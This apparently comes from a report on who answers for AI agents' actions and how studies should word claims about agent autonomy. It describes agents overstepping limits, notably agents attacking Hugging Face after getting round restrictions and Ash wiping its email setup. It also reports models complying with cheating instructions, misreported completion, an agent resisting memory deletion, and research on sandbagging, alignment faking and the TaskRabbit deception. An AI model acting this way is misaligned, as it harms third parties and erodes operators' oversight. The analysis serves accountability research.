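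The agents differed much more. Human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, depending on the task, even though the researchers paid them to follow instructions. The language models carried out about 95% in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task. Whether or not a model's refusal counts as a real refusal, an operator who replaces a person with one of these models loses a delegate who would often have refused. An explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's message reduced compliance the most. An operator can write such a ban in a few seconds, so leaving it out is harder to excuse when the danger is obvious.

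These models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) are old, so the exact rates may not hold for current ones. Each agent also worked alone, and Köbis and colleagues note that their tasks had no social element such as collusion.

### What a vague goal can carry

The die-roll experiment shows that people can convey an intention through an instruction without stating it. The only way to earn more was to report a false number, so nobody who understood the task could set the dial to "maximize profit" and sincerely say they had wanted honest reports.

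Outside the laboratory, vague goals can usually be reached honestly. The operator of the sourdough agent could have meant "grow our community" in dozens of innocent ways, so its vagueness is not evidence against her. An investigator can list the ways of reaching the goal that the operator knew about when giving the instruction. If all the realistic ones involve deception, the goal amounts to a request for deception. If only some do, the investigator needs other evidence to judge whether the operator was asking for deception.

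Suppose a restaurant owner tells his agent to "make the bad reviews go away". He could mean that it should apologise to customers and offer refunds. If he adds "and don't tell me how", that reading becomes much less plausible, because he is deliberately avoiding finding out what the agent does. Criminal lawyers call this wilful blindness, and courts often treat it much like knowledge. His past behaviour matters too. If the agent got rid of a review last month by threatening the customer, and he read about it and repeated the instruction unchanged, the instruction now implies that threats are acceptable.

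A counterfactual test can't supply this evidence, because it concerns the operator's state of mind. Two operators could type the same sentence into the same agent and get the same threat, even though one had counted on it and the other would be appalled by it.

### Many hands

So far there has been one operator and one agent, but responsibility is harder to assign when many people contribute. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is difficult, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. He called this the problem of many hands. A forum of agents has at least as many contributors, including developers, software makers, owners and the platform.

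Suppose the church's 40 deacons, agents with different owners, each send one polite enquiry to a village bakery's website in the same minute. The site fails if it receives more than 30, and the bakery loses a morning's orders. The site would still have failed without any one of the agents, so none of them made a difference under a counterfactual test applied to one agent at a time. Removing ten together would have saved the site, which solves the causal puzzle but doesn't settle which ten owners should have held their agents back.

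One answer is that no owner did anything wrong, because any customer may send an enquiry, so the bakery must bear the loss. Under that rule, nobody is liable for harm as long as enough people contribute to it. The opposite answer is joint and several liability, which lets the bakery recover the whole loss from any one of those liable, who must then pursue the others for their shares. The bakery gets paid, but a retired teacher may have to cover the losses caused by 39 strangers' agents.

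A fairer approach assigns more responsibility to whoever could see and influence the whole group. An ordinary owner sees only her own agent. The owner whose agent called for the enquiries has more to answer for, at least if she knew about the call. The platform can influence the whole group because it can slow down every agent that follows its instruction file. A platform that invites thousands of agents to act together therefore bears more responsibility than its small part in writing any one message would suggest, though it may not be able to see what the agents do on other websites.

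### Four questions to ask about each party

These positions agree on more than their conclusions suggest, and what is useful in them fits into four questions.

1. Was the outcome foreseeable? The question concerns the kind of outcome, not its details, and what someone in that position should have known. A company that trains models should know more than a hobbyist.
2. Was it within the authority given? The instructions, the stated limits and the permissions all count as evidence, and so does what the operator evidently meant by a vague goal.
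3. Could the operator have stopped it, either beforehand or while it was happening, at a reasonable cost?
4. What did the operator do on learning of it? The answer can't change what caused the original outcome, but it affects responsibility for everything that happens afterwards, and it may reveal what the operator wanted all along.

The second question affects what the operator answers for. When an agent acts within its authority, its operator answers for the act much as if the operator had done it. When the agent exceeds its authority, the operator answers for any carelessness in giving it the means to do so. The first and third questions matter most in this case.

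| Question | Scripted persona post | Pricing agents that reach high prices | Attack on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable? | Yes | Increasingly, since researchers published the effect | The kind of event, yes; the target, less clearly |
| Within authority? | Yes | Yes, if the agent could set any price | No |
| Stoppable? | Yes, by editing the file | Each firm can cap its own prices only | Yes, by not resuming the evaluations |
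| Response? | Often to leave the post up | Depends on the firm | Stopped the runs and told the victim |

The lobster prophet is the easy case because its owner wrote its beliefs into a persona file and told it to recruit at every visit. The owner answers for the posts as their author, even if the agent composed every sentence on its own. MJ Rathbun is harder because its operator says they never asked for the attack on Shambaugh. But an instruction not to back down makes quarrels foreseeable, and the operator could have required approval before the agent published anything about a named person. If that account is true, the operator would answer for a lack of care but not for writing the attack.

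A pricing agent has the authority to set each price, but the shopkeeper using it may have wanted only a decent profit. Before Fish and colleagues published their experiments, she could hardly have known that a sentence about long-run profit might keep prices high. A company that sells pricing agents today should know this and warn its customers. Sometimes the advertising is warning enough. Köbis and colleagues describe a rental-pricing algorithm that was advertised as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price" and that, they say, engaged in unlawful price fixing. A landlord who chose it because of that slogan couldn't plausibly claim to be surprised.

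The fourth question is the most revealing for an innocent shopkeeper. Suppose she notices after a month that her prices and her rival's have both risen by a fifth while costs have stayed the same. If she looks into it and sets a cap, she bears little blame. If she is pleased and leaves the agent running, the high prices become her policy, even if they weren't before. But she can't control her rival's agent, so she doesn't answer for everything customers overpay across the market. She may not be legally liable either, because competition law in the United States and the European Union mainly targets firms that coordinate their prices through some agreement or contact, and two agents that only react to each other's prices may have neither.

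In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's instructions plainly excluded the attack, so OpenAI isn't responsible in the way it would be if it had ordered a break-in. But weeks earlier, its staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission and communicate through a message board. That was enough to see that some outside company was at risk, without predicting that the next victim would be Hugging Face. The leaders who lacked this information may deserve little personal blame. The company has less of an excuse, because it could have made sure that the warnings reached them. It also chose the impossible tasks, the large budgets and when to resume.

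OpenAI's response from 19 July counts in its favour, because it began stopping the runs that day and later let in outside investigators. It responded less well to the earlier signals, repairing the package store and resuming the evaluations within about two days. The public record supports holding OpenAI responsible for carelessness as operator. As developer, it also has to answer for training that rewarded agents for getting round restrictions, to the extent that the training contributed to their behaviour.

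### Whether "the AI did it" works in court

The best-known attempt to blame an AI system in court is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of buying the ticket. The chatbot also linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund. In February 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

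In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that this amounted to calling the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. That wording is his, though many accounts of the case attribute it to Air Canada. He called the argument "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was simply part of the airline's website.

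The adjudicator therefore did not need to compare the chatbot to an employee. He found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because it hadn't taken reasonable care to ensure that the chatbot was accurate. The airline offered no evidence about what kind of system the chatbot was, and the decision doesn't bind other courts, so the case offers limited guidance on an agent that takes hundreds of steps, or on a company that had tested its system thoroughly.

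In California, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI may not assert as a defence that the AI autonomously caused the harm. This rule, in section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, covers both developers and operators. It was introduced by AB 316. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) announced the signing of her bill in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*.

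The statute changes less than this suggests. A few months before it passed, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) reported no examples of anyone succeeding with the defence. Claimants still have to prove every element of their case. Technology companies and the state's Chamber of Commerce had objected that the bill might prevent defendants from presenting any evidence about an AI system. Senators amended it that September to clarify which defences and evidence remain, and the final text lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people or organisations.

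An operator in California therefore can't escape liability by arguing that its agent acted autonomously. It can still use the same transcripts to argue that nobody could have foreseen that an agent would do this, which is Matthias's argument about unpredictability, and the court would weigh that argument. The statute was in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. If California law governed a lawsuit over the attack, OpenAI couldn't rely on the agents' autonomy, but Hugging Face would still have to establish duty, breach and the other elements of its claim.

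The European Union's new rules, by contrast, make liability for defective products strict. A claimant must show that a product was defective and caused damage but not that anybody was careless, as Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) includes software among products and, as corrected in May 2026, covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026.

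Several of its provisions fit agents well. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release, and the foreseeable effect of other products that people are likely to use with it. A manufacturer who retains control, for instance by supplying updates, can't escape liability by showing that a software defect arose after the sale. Businesses liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, which is one answer to the problem of many hands. Courts can also order defendants to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if they fail to. A company that withholds an agent's transcripts could therefore lose its case, although it can still rebut the presumption.

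The directive leaves part of the responsibility gap open. Manufacturers escape liability if they prove that the state of scientific and technical knowledge didn't allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under their control. The directive also wouldn't have helped Hugging Face, even if the attack had come later. Only natural persons can claim for their losses, and they can claim for data only if it was destroyed or corrupted and wasn't used for professional purposes. Hugging Face is a company, and OpenAI's agents mostly copied its data.

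The directive also does little to make operators liable. It covers manufacturers and, in some circumstances, importers, distributors and others in the supply chain. A private person who writes a persona file for her own agent is none of these. The directive also exempts free software supplied outside a commercial activity, which may protect the volunteers behind some agent programs. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for AI but withdrew it in 2025, and Micallef Grimaud (2026) explains in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* that national law still largely governs other claims. If an agent in Europe libels somebody on a forum, its owner's liability will depend mainly on national rules written for people.

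## Describing the degree of autonomy in a research report

Most people learn what an agent did from a written account, and a single word in it can shift the credit from a person to a machine. *Agents of Chaos*, a study by Natalie Shapira and colleagues, mentions in one chapter that an agent called Ash had "autonomously posted" a document on Moltbook. The chapter refers to an earlier one, in which Ash's owner asks the agent to summarise the previous day and post about it. Both descriptions may be accurate, since Ash apparently decided what to include. But someone who read only the later chapter would think that posting was the agent's idea.

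### What to report

A researcher can prevent this kind of misreading by reporting nine things, and a reviewer can ask for any that are missing.

| What to report | Why it changes the reading |
|---|---|
| The exact text of the goal | A paraphrase can leave out the phrase that produced the behaviour |
| Persona file and platform instructions, as dated copies | They may be the source of a trait or topic that looks like the agent's own |
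| Tools and permissions, including ordinary ones the agent lacked | An agent may take a drastic step because it can't take the usual one |
| Every human message during the run, with its time | A nudge can restart activity that looks self-sustaining |
| The stopping rule | Persistence means little if the agent had no reason to stop |
| The number of runs, including failed and discarded ones | One success in two attempts is different from one in fifty |
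| How the authors chose their examples | The most striking transcript is rarely typical |
| Comparison conditions | Without them, nobody can tell which input made a difference |
| Who set each layer of the goal | A person may have chosen the end and the agent only the steps |

The inventory of human inputs covers the first three items, but authors easily forget to mention a missing tool. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher emailed a secret to the agent Ash, which belonged to someone else, and then asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting email because its set-up was incomplete. It wiped its own email configuration instead, after the researcher had approved this twice. Its owner no longer had a working mail system, and the secret was still on the provider's server. Ash would probably have deleted only the message if it had had a tool for doing so.

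The same study shows why a report should include human messages. Two agents seemed to be stuck in an endless exchange, and their owner panicked and shut one of them down. In fact, a user had been prompting them every few messages to write more. A report that included only the agents' messages would have made the exchange look like a runaway loop.

Researchers who study a public forum can't fill in the whole list, because they don't have the owners' instructions. They should still list the instructions and mark them as unknown. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026), a survey of commercial agents, uses a convention that would work well here. Its researchers write "None found" if they found no public information about a feature and "None" if they confirmed that it was absent. Reports should likewise distinguish "no human messages found" from "no human messages", because the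 two support very different claims about autonomy. If transcripts contain private material, researchers can remove the content and still publish the time and author of each message.

### Matching the wording to the evidence

| Wording | What the evidence must show |
|---|---|
| "The agents did X" | A log or similar record ties the action to the agents' output |
| "Agents instructed to Y did X" | The same, plus the exact instruction |
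| "X appeared only when agents interacted" | X occurred in runs with contact and never in enough comparable runs without it |
| "Agents chose X" | X first appeared in an agent's output, no input required it, and the agent had a real alternative |

For most Moltbook posts, "the agents did X" is too strong and "an account posted X" is safer, because a person could have submitted the post. "The agents did X" leaves open whose goal the action served, but it still attributes the action to the agents.

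"Agents instructed to Y did X" is a good default wording for experiments. In this form, Fish and colleagues' main result is "agents instructed to maximise long-run profit charged more than the competitive price". This is more informative than "agents colluded" and lets the reader judge how much the instruction contributed. The wording also makes it clear when the instruction nearly guaranteed the result, as in "agents told to answer each other kept answering each other".

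Justifying the word "only" in the third wording requires many runs. If an outcome never appears in 20 runs with isolated agents, its true rate could be as high as about 14%, because at that rate all 20 runs would miss it 5% of the time. After 100 runs without the outcome, that upper limit falls to about 3%. If isolated agents produce the outcome even occasionally, the accurate phrase is "more often when agents interacted".

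The word "chose" is justified for the attack on Hugging Face because OpenAI's instructions excluded the attack, the idea first appeared in the agents' own messages, and the agents could have accepted failing their tasks instead. The word is less clearly justified for the sourdough church, since the agent had just opened a newsletter that contained a joke about worshipping the starter. An author could instead write "After opening the newsletter, the agent founded a church", which gives the order of events without implying that the joke caused the church or that the agent thought of it alone. An author who uses "chose" should define it in a sentence so that readers don't take it as a claim about consciousness.

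"Autonomously" usually needs replacing with the fact behind it, such as "with no human message for six hours".

### Does the label in *Agents of Chaos* fit?

Shapira and colleagues ran six OpenClaw agents, four on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, persistent storage, email and Discord access, and could edit its own operating instructions. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to trick or break the agents. The study describes eleven main cases and five more in which the attempts mostly failed or took an unexpected turn.

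The account of human involvement is unusually frank. People initiated most of the agents' actions and gave most of the high-level direction. The agents could have used timers to pursue their own plans but rarely did, and they kept asking for instructions even when told to act autonomously. Faulty timers may partly explain this. The study also states that words like "believed" and "refused" are shorthand for observable behaviour and self-reports, and that it makes no claims about moral agency or inner experience.

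Shapira and colleagues place the agents at L2 on Mirsky's scale. An L2 agent can carry out defined sub-tasks, while an L3 agent also recognises when a situation is beyond it and hands over to a person. They later add that the agents took actions appropriate to L4 with an L2 understanding. The second description is better because it separates what the agents could do from how well they judged when to do it.

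Several cases fit the label. Ash destroyed its email set-up without consulting its owner. When a researcher asked it to monitor a file, it started two background programs with no end point and announced that the set-up was complete. Others fit less well. The agent Doug refused a researcher's request to move a file, but the agent Mira agreed and moved it. Mira then asked their owner whether it should be stricter. Asking for guidance looks like L3, although Mira had already moved the file.

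The L2 label is a claim about reliability, which the study wasn't designed to measure. The researchers did not estimate failure rates or document every unsuccessful attempt. The cases show that these agents sometimes fail to hand over control when they should, so L2 is a reasonable hypothesis. But a single label for six agents on two models probably hides some variation.

The rating also depends on the scale. An agent that doesn't ask for help when it should gets a lower rating on Mirsky's scale, but needing less user involvement gives it a higher rating on the scale of user roles by Feng, McDonald and Zhang. The rating also depends on whose involvement counts, because the researcher who made the request approved Ash's drastic step while Ash's owner knew nothing about it. An author who reports a level of autonomy should therefore name the scale, the task and the person whose involvement counts.

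Neither scale would show who set the goal, and the study's wording sometimes obscures this. In one test, a researcher told Ash and another agent, Flux, to respond to each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange lasted at least nine days, used about 60,000 tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and produced a protocol for coordinating agents. The researchers write that the agents "defined and worked towards new goals". The agents may have chosen to write a protocol, but a person had already set the subject by opening with a question about agent coordination.

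The study also describes a warning from Doug to Mira as behaviour that "emerged organically". Doug told Mira that the researcher who wanted the file moved was probing their systems. She had already sent both agents the same request, and their owner had reminded them to check their email and handle all replies. Nobody had asked them to share information about her, so it would be fair to write that Doug chose to warn Mira after their owner prompted an email check.

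### Rewriting a claim of spontaneity

Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, analysed 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments from nine days of Moltbook activity. They claim in their abstract that "Agents spontaneously develop governance, economies, tribal identities, and organized religion within 3–5 days".

The evidence for the first three is a keyword search, which found 99,952 mentions of governance and 99,379 of the economy. Agents can mention governance without having formed a government. Keywords can also mislead on this site, as the paper acknowledges in another analysis, where 55.5% of posts matched a cryptocurrency keyword partly because "MOLT" is in the platform's name. Repetition inflates the counts further, since more than half of the comments were exact copies of templates, and one text appeared 10,637 times.

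The evidence for religion is more concrete. The researchers found 50 religion-related communities, including Crustafarianism, which had 153 posts and 51 subscribers, or about 0.2% of the agents in the data. Founding a community took little commitment, since 47.3% of communities died within an hour.

Zhang and colleagues describe a society that matured from tribal bonding to institution building and then to stability. But the site grew from 149 agents on 30 January to more than 27,000 by 5 February, so the topics could have changed because different agents arrived, even if no agent changed its behaviour. The supposedly stable phase also includes 5 February, when the four accounts that Li found commenting seconds apart were at their busiest. Those four wrote 28% of the comments in this dataset.

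None of this shows whether the behaviour was spontaneous, because the data contain posts but not the owners' prompts. The limitations section mentions the keywords, the short period and the design of agent software, but not what owners told their agents. The researchers infer from the daily rhythm of posting that people run most agents interactively. Timing is weak evidence for that, but if the inference is correct, it is a reason to doubt the word "spontaneously".

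A version of the sentence that the data support would be longer:

> Between 28 January and 5 February 2026, as Moltbook grew to 27,269 agents, accounts registered as agents posted text containing keywords we associate with governance, trade, group identity and religion. They created 50 religion-related communities, including Crustafarianism, which had 51 subscribers. We do not know what their owners had told them to do, and we did not compare them with agents working alone.

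| Original | Replacement | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| "Agents" | "accounts registered as agents" | People could post through these accounts |
| "spontaneously" | A statement that the owners' instructions are unknown | The dataset has no prompts |
| "develop governance, economies, tribal identities" | "posted text containing keywords" | The method counts words, not institutions |
| "organized religion" | The number of communities and the size of one | Readers can judge the scale for themselves |
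| "within 3–5 days" | The dates and the growth in agents | Newcomers may account for the change in topics |
| No mention of a comparison | A statement that there was none | Without one, the outcome can't be attributed to interaction |

The new version is duller, but it keeps the part worth explaining, that a forum for agents had dozens of religious communities within days. To justify "spontaneously", the researchers would need the persona files and messages behind at least a random sample of those communities.

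The paper's main argument, however, is sceptical. Only 4.1% of the pairs of agents that interacted did so in both directions, and the researchers call the agents' social life an illusion. They also leave open whether the agents were coordinating around shared beliefs or reproducing patterns from their training data. Other papers have repeated the bolder claim without these doubts. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) lists "spontaneous institution building" among the site's phenomena, citing Zhang and colleagues. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) goes further and suggests, based on earlier studies, that the site offers an "objective, uninfluenced view" of how autonomous systems organise themselves.

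Reports can also overstate the evidence for human involvement. In *MoltNet*, Feng and colleagues write that Li's timing method revealed that humans initiated many viral phenomena, but Li had only inferred this from irregular posting.

A report can word its claims more carefully and still discuss emergent behaviour. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) mentions the debate over human presence on Moltbook and claims only that activity there shows many of the statistical regularities found in human communities. That claim would hold even if people had prompted half the posts. *Governance by Design* (2026) calls the evidence for emergent social phenomena "real but preliminary" and cites a 6.7% success rate on cooperative tasks, which it treats as evidence of detectable coordination but not of a robust ability to cooperate.

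### Anecdotes, missing controls and mental-state language

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) criticises similar habits in research on scheming, meaning an AI system's covert and strategic pursuit of goals its developers don't want. It compares this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", and stories like this persuaded many people that apes could use language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then recorded every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. A full log of human messages likewise shows where people prompted an agent's behaviour.

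Anecdotes about AI behaviour can leave out what humans contributed. In a famous story from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, the model tried to hire a worker through TaskRabbit and falsely claimed to be blind so that the worker would solve a test meant to keep out bots. People who retell the story often leave out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and used the web on the model's behalf.

Summerfield and colleagues also object to missing controls. One study concluded that models could deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous knowledge, but the researchers had instructed or trained them to do so, so the models may simply have been following instructions. By contrast, Summerfield and colleagues praise an Anthropic experiment that isolated the part of the prompt that mattered by varying only whether the model was supposedly talking to a free or a paying user. They still object to that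 paper's language, because it uses the word "pretending" 137 times to describe the model. Pretending implies a stable identity behind the act, and they doubt that a model which can play any role has one.

Shapira and colleagues partly defend anecdotes, arguing that a single counterexample is enough to prove that a system is vulnerable. This is right for claims that an agent *can* do something. To support a claim that agents *tend* to do it, a report needs to state how often they do it, and if it claims they do it unprompted, it needs to include the prompts they were given.

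One part of the critique by Summerfield and colleagues is now weaker. Much of the evidence they questioned came from fictional scenarios written to tempt a model into misbehaving, but the attack on Hugging Face a year later was real, and OpenAI's agents took part in it against their instructions. The critique's call for controls still applies, because the test OpenAI ran afterwards changed two things at once.

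The best defence of mental-state language is that it can help people predict behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *The Intentional Stance* (1987) that people can often predict what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Someone playing against a chess program does better by assuming it wants to protect its queen than by reading its code. If such predictions keep succeeding, the description is useful whatever the program is made of. Summerfield and colleagues accept that mental-state terms can be part of a reasonable description, but want authors to be cautious when a simpler explanation would do.

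Both sides' concerns lead to the practical test of whether the goal language predicts something that a simpler description doesn't. *Agents of Chaos* provides a test case. Ash had named six researchers in a public post without their consent. One of them complained and rejected every remedy, and Ash made larger and larger concessions until it agreed to leave the server. The study attributes this to exploited "guilt", and the quotation marks are its own. A simpler account is that Ash gave in to whoever had pressed it last. That account correctly predicts that Ash would agree at once when its owner told it to stay.

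However, Ash also refused to delete its entire memory file, even when several parties pressed it. The simpler account doesn't predict this, while "Ash had a goal of keeping its memory" does. One conversation can't settle the matter, but a researcher could repeat it many times, asking Ash to delete either its memory or an unimportant file of the same length. If Ash gave up the unimportant file but protected its memory, the goal description would have predicted its behaviour correctly. "Guilt" would need a separate test, such as applying the same pressure when Ash had done nothing wrong.

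### Existing documentation tools

Several existing tools cover part of the reporting list. The compendium of agent tests by Lassiter and Bent can help authors specify what they mean by "agent", so that readers don't compare a system that calls one tool with a system that works for a week. Its measures mostly concern performance rather than autonomy, though. One of them gives an agent a point for the best use of a tool and deducts a point for misuse and half a point for ignoring a better tool. An agent could score perfectly on this measure while following a script its owner wrote.

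*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) was the first public database of AI agent products. Staufer and colleagues followed it with an index that records 45 fields for each of 30 agents, including approval requirements, monitoring and emergency stops. They found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 entries. They use "autonomy" to mean automation without a human in the loop, not independent volition, and other authors could copy this definition in a sentence. Researchers can learn from an index entry what a product normally allows, but not what a particular owner changed or typed.

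Feng and colleagues, who devised the scale of user roles, propose autonomy certificates. A developer would submit an agent to an independent body, with evidence that it operates at a certain level and no higher. The body would test the agent and certify a maximum level for a particular combination of model, prompts, tools and environment. A change to any of these could invalidate the certificate. Certificates are sensible for a stable product but awkward for an OpenClaw agent, which can rewrite its own persona file overnight, or for a forum like Moltbook, whose instructions kept changing. A certificate also covers only one agent's maximum level, so it doesn't describe what a group of agents did or who gave them their goals.

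The testing procedure behind the certificates may be more useful to researchers than the certificates, because the agent's human helper records each intervention. That record is most of what a reader needs to judge autonomy in execution.

For experiments, the closest existing reporting format comes from agent-based modelling, in which researchers simulate many simple programmed agents, such as fish in a shoal. In 2006 the ecologist Volker Grimm and colleagues proposed the ODD protocol, short for Overview, Design concepts and Details. It provides a standard order for describing a model's purpose, its agents, the schedule of events, the starting state and the rules. Researchers using it also state which results emerge from the agents' behaviour and which the rules more or less impose. For the simulated towns in *Emergence World*, they would state that the designers imposed the 70% voting threshold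 and the agents drafted the individual laws.

The ODD protocol works best when a reader can rebuild the agents from their written rules. Nobody can do that with a language model, so an author would have to give the exact model version and save the full prompts, including any files that the agents rewrote during the run. Unlike a simulated fish, a language-model agent can also receive messages from the researcher partway through, so the author would need to add a log of human messages.
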